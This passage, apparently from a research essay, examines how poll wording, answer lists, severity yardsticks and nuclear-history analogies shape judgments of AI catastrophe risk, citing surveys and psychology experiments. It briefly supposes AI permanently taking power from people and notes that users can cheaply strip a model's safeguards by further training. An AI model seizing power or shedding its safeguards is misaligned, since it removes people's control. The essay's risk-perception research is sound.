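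The value of 0.5 for w is only an illustration, and it is too high for many AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so an equal share was 20 percent. If w were 0.5, every answer would be at least half of that, or 10 percent. But the median answer for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent, so under this formula at least half the researchers had a w of 0.25 or less.

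In the polls where people picked one or three causes, a longer list can take choices away from AI by offering something they consider more likely. Partition dependence doesn't directly explain these polls, because nobody in them divided up 100 percent, and people who pick nuclear war because they think it most likely will usually still pick it from a longer list. Rethink Priorities listed only four other specific causes and AI still got 4 percent, which suggests that AI's low score came mainly from the limit of one choice.

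### When the separate pathways have numbers

Support theory predicts that listing the ways an AI catastrophe could happen will usually make it seem more likely. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found the opposite in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2023), which reports experiments on other topics. People judged an outcome less likely when they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways leading to it. This happened with both good and bad outcomes, even when the researchers also stated the total probability.

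A report might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6 percent. A more detailed version might split this into 3 percent from loss of control, 2 percent from an engineered pandemic and 1 percent from war. Readers who form an impression from the three smaller numbers instead of adding them up will think a catastrophe is less likely.

Karmarkar and Kupor found that learning about another low-probability pathway to an outcome made the outcome seem less likely, even when the pathway raised its actual probability. If the same is true of AI, a researcher who adds a newly discovered route to catastrophe with a 0.5 percent chance to a report might leave readers less worried.

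The two findings are compatible because people did different things in the experiments. Tversky and Koehler's students had to estimate the probability of each cause of death themselves, and naming the causes gave them more to think about. Karmarkar and Kupor told people the probabilities, each of which was necessarily smaller than the total. So listing AI scenarios should tend to raise concern if the list has no numbers, and lower it if each scenario has a small probability beside it. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to read the total probability alone, with named scenarios, or with scenarios and their probabilities.

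### Likelihood and impact in 2018

Before ChatGPT, AI ranked low even when a survey didn't ask people to rank hazards or choose among them. GovAI's 2018 survey of Americans asked about the likelihood and impact of each global risk separately. According to its appendix *Additional data analysis results*, respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" an average likelihood of 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Its average impact was 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4, and only failure to address climate change scored lower.

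Asking about likelihood and impact separately made a big difference for weapons of mass destruction, which had the third-lowest likelihood, at 49 percent, but the highest impact, at 3.04. They would have ranked near AI in a survey of likelihood alone and far above it in a survey of impact alone.

The labels probably mattered too. "Failure to address climate change", which describes government inaction, had the lowest impact score of all 15 risks, at 2.25, while "extreme weather events", which describes disasters, scored 2.73. "Harmful consequences of AI" could cover anything from biased software to extinction, so the 45 percent is not an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

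### Where AI ranks now

YouGov's August 2025 poll ranked AI fifth among 11 possible causes of extinction, with 16 percent, behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent), a pandemic (26 percent) and an asteroid (22 percent). That September, YouGov asked 1,101 other Americans the same question after a series of questions about the end of the world in Christian belief. AI fell to seventh, with 12 percent, according to YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025).

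The religious questions may have reminded people of other ways the world could end, but the share choosing a religious apocalypse rose only from 12 to 14 percent. The fall in AI's share is about as large as sampling error could produce. AI's rank is even less reliable, because AI, earthquakes and volcanoes, and a religious apocalypse were within three points of one another in September. Nuclear war led by at least 16 points both times, so small changes in wording are unlikely to change its rank.

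Surveys of general attitudes to AI similarly depend on the answer options. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, but the size of each group varied with the options offered. In a Pew survey that offered a middle option, 37 percent chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

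Surveys about AI alone find much more concern than the 12 or 16 percent on YouGov's lists. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In Britain, a December 2025 YouGov survey found that 75 percent were concerned AI could threaten humanity. These results don't contradict the lists, because people can be concerned about a possible threat without ranking it among the three most likely causes of extinction.

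The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters surveyed in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because someone who is struggling to pay rent may care a great deal about extinction and still have two more pressing issues.

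AI ranks higher in some recent surveys that ask about broader worries. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reported that 64 percent of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while only 26 percent said the same about AI. In 2026 the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Concern may well have grown, but these figures can't show by how much because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

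In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, fear of AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026, just behind fear of another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Both ranked above climate change. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before.

The 2026 list included several fears about AI, including that it would harm the environment, replace people at work and damage personal relationships. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) lists only one fear under artificial intelligence, that it would replace people in the workforce, and 49.2 percent were afraid or very afraid of that. Some of AI's rise in the ranking may therefore be due to the new questions. Each AI item also mentions another worry, such as politics or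 the economy. The top fear in both years was corrupt government officials, so some people who fear AI's effect on politics may be expressing a general distrust of politics.

Splitting another hazard into several entries can push AI down a ranking. In the World Economic Forum's 2025–2026 survey, leaders and experts estimated the severity of global risks. Over a ten-year period, extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical changes to Earth systems took the top three places, misinformation came fourth, and adverse outcomes of AI came fifth. If the Forum had combined the three environmental risks into one, and that risk had still come first, AI would have been third.

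## Using a known disaster to measure severity

Rankings show which danger worries people most, but not how bad they think each one would be. One way to find out is with a severity yardstick, a known disaster used as the unit or threshold for judging another. For example, a council might describe a possible flood as twice as bad as the last one. Residents who remember that flood will understand immediately, but they may also expect the same streets to flood.

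### At least as bad as nuclear war

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind language models. One item asked whether they agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly lead this century to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46 percent) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53 percent).

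The statement drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36 percent understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about AI's harms. Others objected to the word "decisions", because people choose a system's training data, its design and where to use it. A researcher could therefore disagree with the statement while expecting AI to do enormous damage.

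Agreement is also hard to interpret. About 23 percent of respondents thought such a catastrophe plausible but still expected NLP research to be good for the world overall. They made up roughly two-thirds of those who agreed. Some of them may have had a very small chance in mind, since "plausible" doesn't specify a probability.

The phrase "at least as bad as" sets a minimum severity but doesn't specify what the catastrophe would look like. An engineered pandemic would count if it did enough harm. But someone who reads about AI making decisions and then about nuclear war may picture a computer launching missiles. If they trust governments to keep people in charge of the missiles, they may disagree without considering a pandemic. The survey had no question about what respondents pictured, so we don't know how often this happened.

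Summaries can also blur the difference between a catastrophe at least as bad as a known disaster and one that resembles it. The paper shortens the item to "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", a label respondents never saw. A reader who sees only this label could take it to mean a disaster about as large as a nuclear war, or one involving nuclear weapons. The press release for the CAIS statement similarly turned a sentence about priority into "on scale with nuclear war".

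People also disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) cites the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg on how many people the United States expected to kill if it carried out its war plan. The figure rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961, as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic ones. Ellsberg thought the true risk included the deaths of nearly everyone in the northern hemisphere.

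Suppose two researchers both think AI could plausibly kill 500 million people. Asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war, one agrees because she pictures a war that kills 200 million, while the other disagrees because he pictures one that kills several billion. The survey records them as disagreeing about AI even though their views of it are the same. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that reference points such as the Industrial Revolution, which they used in another item, may mean different things to different readers.

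### How much worse extinction would be

A nuclear war with survivors would be a poor measure of how bad extinction is if people thought extinction was uniquely bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because only extinction rules out a recovery and everything that might follow it.

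In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad, in studies with 2,507 people. The main experiments described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction uniquely bad.

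Chance decided which version of the outcomes each person read. In the two samples of the general public, these shares found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
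| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the lost future. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86 percent of those who read the basic version already found extinction uniquely bad.

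Someone who considers only the number of deaths should choose the first difference, because in a world of eight billion people, killing 80 percent means 6.4 billion deaths and killing everyone adds only 1.6 billion more. So the result shows that most people don't treat the loss of humanity's future as a large separate harm unless something draws their attention to it, not that they are bad at arithmetic.

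Most people in these experiments knew that one outcome left survivors, but they still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. So comparing extinction from AI with nuclear war may not make extinction seem far worse, even to readers who notice that a nuclear war would leave survivors. A writer who calls extinction from AI "worse than nuclear war" may need to explain why the survivors matter.

Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "nuclear war" with "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to specify the cause. They also changed "peace" to "no catastrophe", in case the pleasant associations of "peace" affected the answers. "Nuclear war" has strong associations too, but the experiments don't show whether those affect answers, because no version kept the phrase.

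People also disagree about how bad human extinction would be. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of American participants and 70 percent of Chinese participants said human extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. If a survey asked whether an AI disaster would be "as bad as extinction", people who said yes would mean very different things.

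### Why large death tolls feel alike

People may also struggle to use a disaster as a unit of severity because their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Psychologists call this psychic numbing. Slovic and Lin illustrate it with a curve that rises steeply for the first life at risk and then flattens, so that a threat to 88 people feels about the same as a threat to 87. The curve's shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses.

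A simple version of the curve is:

felt badness = (number of deaths)^a

If a is 1, every death adds the same amount to how bad a disaster feels, and if a is less than 1, each death adds less than the one before. If a were 0.5, for illustration, two million deaths would feel about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000, although the toll is 20 times as high. The death of everyone on Earth would feel about 89 times as bad as a million deaths, although the toll would be 8,000 times as high.

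Slovic and Lin contrast this with two ways people might value lives if they thought carefully. They might count every life equally, so the total rises in a straight line, or give each further death more weight once losses threaten the survival of a whole group, so the line curves upwards. Schubert and colleagues' results suggest that most people don't take the second view of humanity unprompted. But numbing can't fully explain those results, because people gave different answers about zebras than about humans even though the numbers were the same.

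Much of the evidence on numbing concerns help for strangers. *Compassion Fade* describes work by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues in which people valued saving a life less in a larger tragedy. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that people used fewer emotional words as daily cases and deaths rose. This is consistent with numbing, but people may also have grown used to the pandemic.

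The effect doesn't always appear. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Extinction also differs from a charity appeal because the person answering would be among the dead. *The Risks We Dread* proposes that fear for one's own community works differently from sympathy for distant strangers. On that account, people fear a risk that kills 100 people more than one that kills 10, but about as much as one that kills 1,000. If so, people might dread nuclear war and an AI catastrophe about equally, since either could kill everyone they know.

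### How one death toll changes the judgment of another

A number that means little by itself can mean more beside another number, as with the music dictionaries that Hsee's participants valued separately and together. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic and others, reports a test of this with death tolls. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults read a mock news article about a war with Iran. In the article, the United States was on course to win on the ground. Participants chose between continuing the ground war and ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city.

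The researchers told some people that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill two million. They also varied the expected number of American troops killed in the ground war from 100 to 40,000, and gave some people no number. Support for the less deadly strike rose from 13.8 percent when the article gave no number for troop deaths to 50 percent when it gave 40,000. Support for the deadlier strike rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. The versions without a number went out about a month after the others, so comparisons with them are slightly less reliable.

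Support for the two strikes was similar until expected troop losses reached 8,000, even though one would kill 100,000 civilians and the other two million. After that, some people seem to have compared troop deaths directly with civilian deaths. Forty thousand troops is 40 percent of 100,000 civilians but only 2 percent of two million. One person found five civilians for each soldier easier to accept than the much higher ratio for the larger strike.

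Another result supports the idea of a flattening curve. The strike had more support in the version where it cut expected troop losses from 8,000 to zero than in the one where it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although it saved 8,000 soldiers in both.

Later in the survey, everyone could choose between the ground war and both strikes:

| | First saw the strike killing 100,000 | First saw the strike killing two million |
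|---|---|---|
| Supported the only strike on offer | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose the smaller strike when offered both | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Chose the larger strike when offered both | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Chose either strike when offered both | 32.2% | 40.0% |

When people saw only one strike, a toll 20 times as high reduced support by just four percentage points. When they saw both strikes, about seven times as many people chose the smaller one as the larger one. The comparison led people to give weight to the difference in tolls, but it also made the smaller strike look merciful, and one person who disliked the idea called it "kind of like a bargain".

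Some of the rise from 27.6 to 40 percent is reasonable, because a person can consistently reject a strike that kills two million and accept one that kills 100,000. In the other group, 31.6 percent accepted the smaller strike without having seen the larger one. This suggests that the lower death toll accounts for about four points of the rise, leaving about eight unexplained.

Contrast with the larger strike may explain those eight points, or people may have tried to be consistent. Many in the first group had already rejected the strike that killed 100,000 and may not have wanted to change their answer, while people in the second group had never had to reject it. In either case, the first death toll affected how people judged the second, because both groups ended up with the same three options and differed only by random assignment in which strike they saw first.

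Thinking about a smaller disaster can also change how people judge extinction. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century for governments and society to make preventing it their highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent. Another randomly chosen group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5 percent. Considering the city first seems to have made extinction look more severe, so a smaller chance of it was enough to make prevention the highest priority.

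The shift was small compared with the difference in deaths. Someone who required a 20 percent chance for the city and weighed every life equally would require only 0.0025 percent for extinction. Some of the shift may have come from a wish to seem consistent, since demanding a higher probability for the larger disaster would look odd.

The comparison changed people's stated threshold but not their priorities. Participants also rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether they would put limited resources into preventing extinction or into problems such as healthcare and homelessness. The average was 0.54 without the question about the city and 0.64 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In another experiment, a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by its harm didn't change priorities either. Comparing an outcome to a known disaster may make it seem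 worse without persuading people to spend more on preventing it.

None of these experiments mentioned AI. If the nuclear results carry over, an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people might seem more tolerable to someone who had just read about human extinction. The closest test on AI gives some reason for doubt, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't reliably make AI's present harms seem smaller. But those headlines described a threat, while people in the nuclear experiment had to choose between terrible options, and having to choose may be what makes the lesser one acceptable.

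### Defining severity without a comparison

A survey can define catastrophe by an amount of harm instead of by comparison to another disaster. The 2022 forecasting tournament set its threshold at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Forecasters who disagree about nuclear war can still apply the same threshold. But a count of deaths leaves out a future in which AI permanently takes power from people without killing many of them. It also doesn't correct for numbing, since 800 million deaths may not feel much worse than 80 million.

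Grace and colleagues included disempowerment in their survey of AI researchers, but they had to describe it as "similarly permanent and severe" to extinction, which made extinction the standard for judging its severity. A researcher who thinks humans could live comfortably under machine control may not consider disempowerment similar to extinction, while another may consider it worse.

A rubric defines several levels of severity for different kinds of harm. GovAI's 2018 survey had used a plain 0-to-4 impact scale, which left people to decide what made an impact large. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and could consult definitions for ten kinds of harm. The top three levels included these:

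| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

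The severity scale covers losses that a death count misses, and it lets experts express uncertainty about how bad the harm would be. But it puts two million deaths in the same category as extinction. The categories were broad enough to help experts compare 24 risks, many far from fatal, but they can't show how much of the probability experts gave to "catastrophic" was for extinction.

The rubric also implies a rate of exchange between money and deaths, as does any table that puts the two in the same row. The catastrophic level starts at $100 billion or just over one million deaths, which is about $100,000 per death. If the severe level starts at 100 deaths, its minimum of $100 million is $1 million per death. A life would then be worth ten times as much money at the severe level as at the catastrophic level, though the rubric's designers may not have intended this.

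Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture or count. Two experts who agreed about what would happen could then rate the same risk differently because one thought about money and the other about deaths.

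The researchers chose the thresholds partly by trial and error. They originally set the financial minimum for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They didn't change the severe level, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

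A rubric can fail altogether when a risk doesn't fit its categories. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare and rights of AI systems, which might be able to suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm covered this, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts and cautioned against taking the low scores to mean that experts thought the risk was unimportant.

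Different definitions also make probabilities easy to misread. The Delphi experts' 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities is far higher than the estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. A headline could accurately call both figures the chance of a catastrophe from AI, but the Delphi study used a far lower threshold than the 2022 tournament. The forecasters also differed, and AI had advanced in the meantime.

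## How historical analogies steer policy choices

People who compare AI with a known danger often recommend the policies governments used to address that danger. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. Klyman and Piliero cite both proposals as examples of policymakers turning to nuclear weapons for guidance after ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject. Two people equally worried about AI may want different policies because one is thinking of nuclear weapons and the other of a pandemic.

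### From likeness to remedy

A historical analogy is an inference that two events alike in one respect are also alike in another. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) break this reasoning into steps. A person recalls a past case, matches its parts to parts of the present one, and infers that the two are alike in further ways. To make a prediction, the person must also assume that what caused the past outcome could cause a similar one now. If harsh treatment of a country led to war before, then harsh treatment of a similar country may lead to war again. A policy argument adds that governments should do whatever worked last time or avoid whatever failed.

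The argument for controlling computer chips shows all of these steps. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips. Governments slowed the spread of bombs by restricting nuclear material, so they might slow the spread of dangerous AI by restricting chips. Several of the works Hatz reviews include such a proposal.

The argument for controlling AI chips like nuclear material can go wrong at any step. The two may not be comparable, since chips aren't radioactive and are therefore harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it. The explanation for why nuclear controls worked may also be wrong. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and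 both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If so, restricting chips without a similar shared interest would copy the treaty's methods but not the reason it worked. Even effective chip controls could block more beneficial uses than nuclear controls do, because a country can run nuclear power stations without bomb-grade uranium, but the same chips train both helpful and harmful models.

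People also choose analogies to support policies they already favour. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* gives the example of Americans who wanted more military interventions and promoted a version of the Vietnam War in which the United States could have won. Schuman and Rieger (1992), in *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, describe a debate over war with Iraq that was largely about whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the better comparison. Research has found that people's support for military intervention correlates with the past war they prefer as a comparison. But hawks may prefer the Second World War because it supports their case, so an experiment has to supply the analogy to show that it changes people's minds.

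### Irrelevant reminders of past wars

The best-known experiment of this kind used reminders that had no bearing on the decision. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science undergraduates a fictional crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. Some students read a version that recalled the Second World War, in which refugees escaped in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during much of that war.

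Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response than those who read the Vietnam version, even though reminders such as the name of a building are no evidence of whether intervention will succeed. The lesson usually drawn from the Second World War is that giving in to an aggressor invites more aggression, while the one usually drawn from Vietnam is that intervening in a distant conflict can end in defeat after a long and damaging war. The two groups gave about the same ratings of how similar the crisis was to each war, so they probably didn't realise that the reminders had influenced them.

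Gilovich found a similar effect among people with professional experience. In two further studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

All three studies were small, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Later researchers seem to have run related experiments instead of repeating the original. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments using real events. In the first two, people read that the Second World War broke out either because the Versailles Treaty of 1919 was too harsh on Germany or because the Munich Agreement of 1938 was too soft. They next read a news article, presented as part of a separate study, that described the American position in nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory.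 They then estimated how likely Iran was to use its nuclear programme for peaceful or military purposes.

If people apply the lesson they have just read, they should be more pessimistic about a conciliatory policy after reading that softness caused the war, and about an uncompromising policy after reading that harshness caused it. In the first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, expectations were about 12 points lower on a 200-point scale when American policy matched the supposed mistake. In the second, with 392 British adults, the overall difference was close to zero.

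Across all four experiments, the lessons shifted predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations. The shift was 0.24 among people whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below the mean. This fits the idea that people rely on a past case when they have little other information. Many people know little about how AI systems work, so they may be more open than specialists to a comparison with nuclear weapons. But the experiments tested predictions about foreign policy, and a person who makes a gloomier prediction may not support a different policy.

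### When a leader draws the comparison

Gilovich hid the reminders in the background, but politicians usually state their analogies openly. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested open analogies in three experiments with 4,444 Americans. People read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response. Some also read a historical comparison the president used to justify the decision.

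| Crisis | President's decision | Comparison | Clear rise in approval of the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | Strong military response | Munich Agreement | Yes |
| China builds a base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban Missile Crisis | Yes |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War | Yes |
| Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike instead of regime change | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | No |

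On average, a historical comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points, and positive views of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. A politician who compares AI with the early nuclear age may therefore gain more in reputation than in support for the policy.

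Most participants who didn't read a comparison were given no justification, so some of the effect may have come from reading any reason. The third experiment tested this with the Taiwan crisis. The president cited Munich, a gut feeling or the advice of government experts, and each justification led to the same conclusion about China's aims. Munich was more persuasive than the gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues found no clear difference between Munich and the experts. Many warnings about AI already come from experts, and adding a historical comparison might not make them much more persuasive, though the experiment didn't test the two together.

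The comparisons used in the Iran crisis warned against regime change, but they didn't show that a limited strike would work. Blair and colleagues think this is probably why the comparisons failed to raise approval. Someone who uses nuclear history only to show what went wrong might have the same trouble winning support for an alternative.

Blair and colleagues found stronger support for the influence of analogies than most earlier studies did. They describe previous evidence as showing, on balance, weak effects or none, including for the claim that a government should manage its budget like a household. Analogies may work better in foreign policy, where people often know little about a crisis when it begins. AI policy is similar in that respect, but no experiment has tested whether analogies have the same effect there.

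### Crime as a beast or a virus

A single word can also imply a remedy. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and suggest what the city should do. Two versions of the report gave the same facts, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. People who read the beast version were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest looking for root causes and introducing social reforms. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the crime statistics and very few mentioned the metaphor.

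Gerard Steen and colleagues failed to find the effect in four follow-up experiments published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they recorded people's preferences before showing them the report. Reading about crime made people favour tougher enforcement whichever version they saw. The original experiments couldn't have shown this because every version contained a metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed, so researchers needed to update which policies they classed as enforcement and which as reform. After making that update, the pair again found an effect of the metaphor in two new experiments.

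The disagreement makes sense if the true effect is small. A 2002 meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard found an average correlation of 0.07 between the use of a metaphor and persuasion, equivalent to about 0.14 standard deviations. The average effect of a numerical anchor is roughly six times as large. Sopory and Dillard compared metaphors with literal wording, so their figure is only a rough guide to the difference between two competing metaphors.

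*From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, cites decades of research as showing that metaphors for subjects such as crime can unconsciously change behaviour. The failed replications are a reason to be more cautious than that. A person who calls AI a thief is probably revealing an attitude, but the word may do little to change anyone else's.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

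Hatz's review sorts the 43 works on AI and nuclear history into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country. Each area draws on a different part of nuclear history and leads to different advice.

Works on early development look mainly at the years just before and after the first atomic bomb. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb, with limited success at best. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and little time would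 remain.

In the same period, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues say it did so because it believed the plan would preserve American dominance, and they warn that rivals will also resist AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Other scholars find the failed plan encouraging because it shows that a great power once seriously considered giving up control of its most powerful weapon.

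Writing on AI strategy borrows from nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a version for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country might not try to gain dominance by building superintelligent AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. Other proposals are modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. They would share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules and restrict chips for those that don't.

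The IAEA is one of the most popular models for an international AI institution, but most works that discuss it also stress its limits. The agency has struggled to enforce its rules, and inspectors can examine uranium more easily than software that changes every few months. Some scholars prefer to monitor chips, or to combine features of several institutions.

Proposals for domestic AI regulation draw on the safety of nuclear power stations rather than on nuclear weapons. One would require developers to show that a new AI system's risks fall below a set threshold before they proceed. Another borrows from laws that make nuclear operators liable for accidents, often up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic, because regulators already have experience with such rules in nuclear power, aviation and medicine.

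### Can an analogy help without a close likeness?

Hatz mainly concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even if AI isn't much like a bomb. It gives scholars a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and deterrence. It helps them identify policies that would fail, sometimes because the two technologies differ. It also makes ambitious proposals, such as an international monopoly on the largest computing facilities, easier to discuss seriously.

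Critics reply that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear policy to work on it. Klyman and Piliero first argue that inspectors can look for uranium enrichment to bomb grade because it has no peaceful use. AI has no equivalent dividing line, because a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

AI is also harder to detect and contain than nuclear technology. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border attracts attention, but anyone can copy an openly released model. A user can then cheaply remove its safeguards with some extra training. Private firms lead AI development, whereas state programmes produced the first nuclear weapons. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

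Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the disagreement over AI with the alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. A government may refuse intrusive inspections for a danger it doesn't believe in, even if inspectors know what to look for.

The critics of copying the IAEA have the stronger case, and much of the literature Hatz reviews supports them. Their objections are weaker against other uses of the nuclear comparison. The Baruch Plan's lesson that rivals distrust an agreement that favours its author can apply to AI, even though AI is a general-purpose technology. Klyman and Piliero themselves think the United States and China could share AI safety technology, much as the Americans shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

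Hatz's review can't show how useful most researchers find the nuclear analogy, because it included only works that drew explicitly on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Scholars who thought the analogy worthless had less reason to write such a work. The review also left out discussions of the analogy that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory.

A scholar who spends months comparing two technologies can notice where the comparison fails and learn from it, but a reader who sees the phrase "an IAEA for AI" in a headline may assume that inspectors could do for AI what they do for uranium. Hatz's defence applies to the scholar's use of analogy, while the experiments on wars and crime are closer to the headline reader's.

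### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Some critics would keep the nuclear comparison but choose a different part of it. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Explosions kill people at once and in known places, but the effects of a nuclear winter would spread through harvests, trade and governments in ways that are hard to predict.

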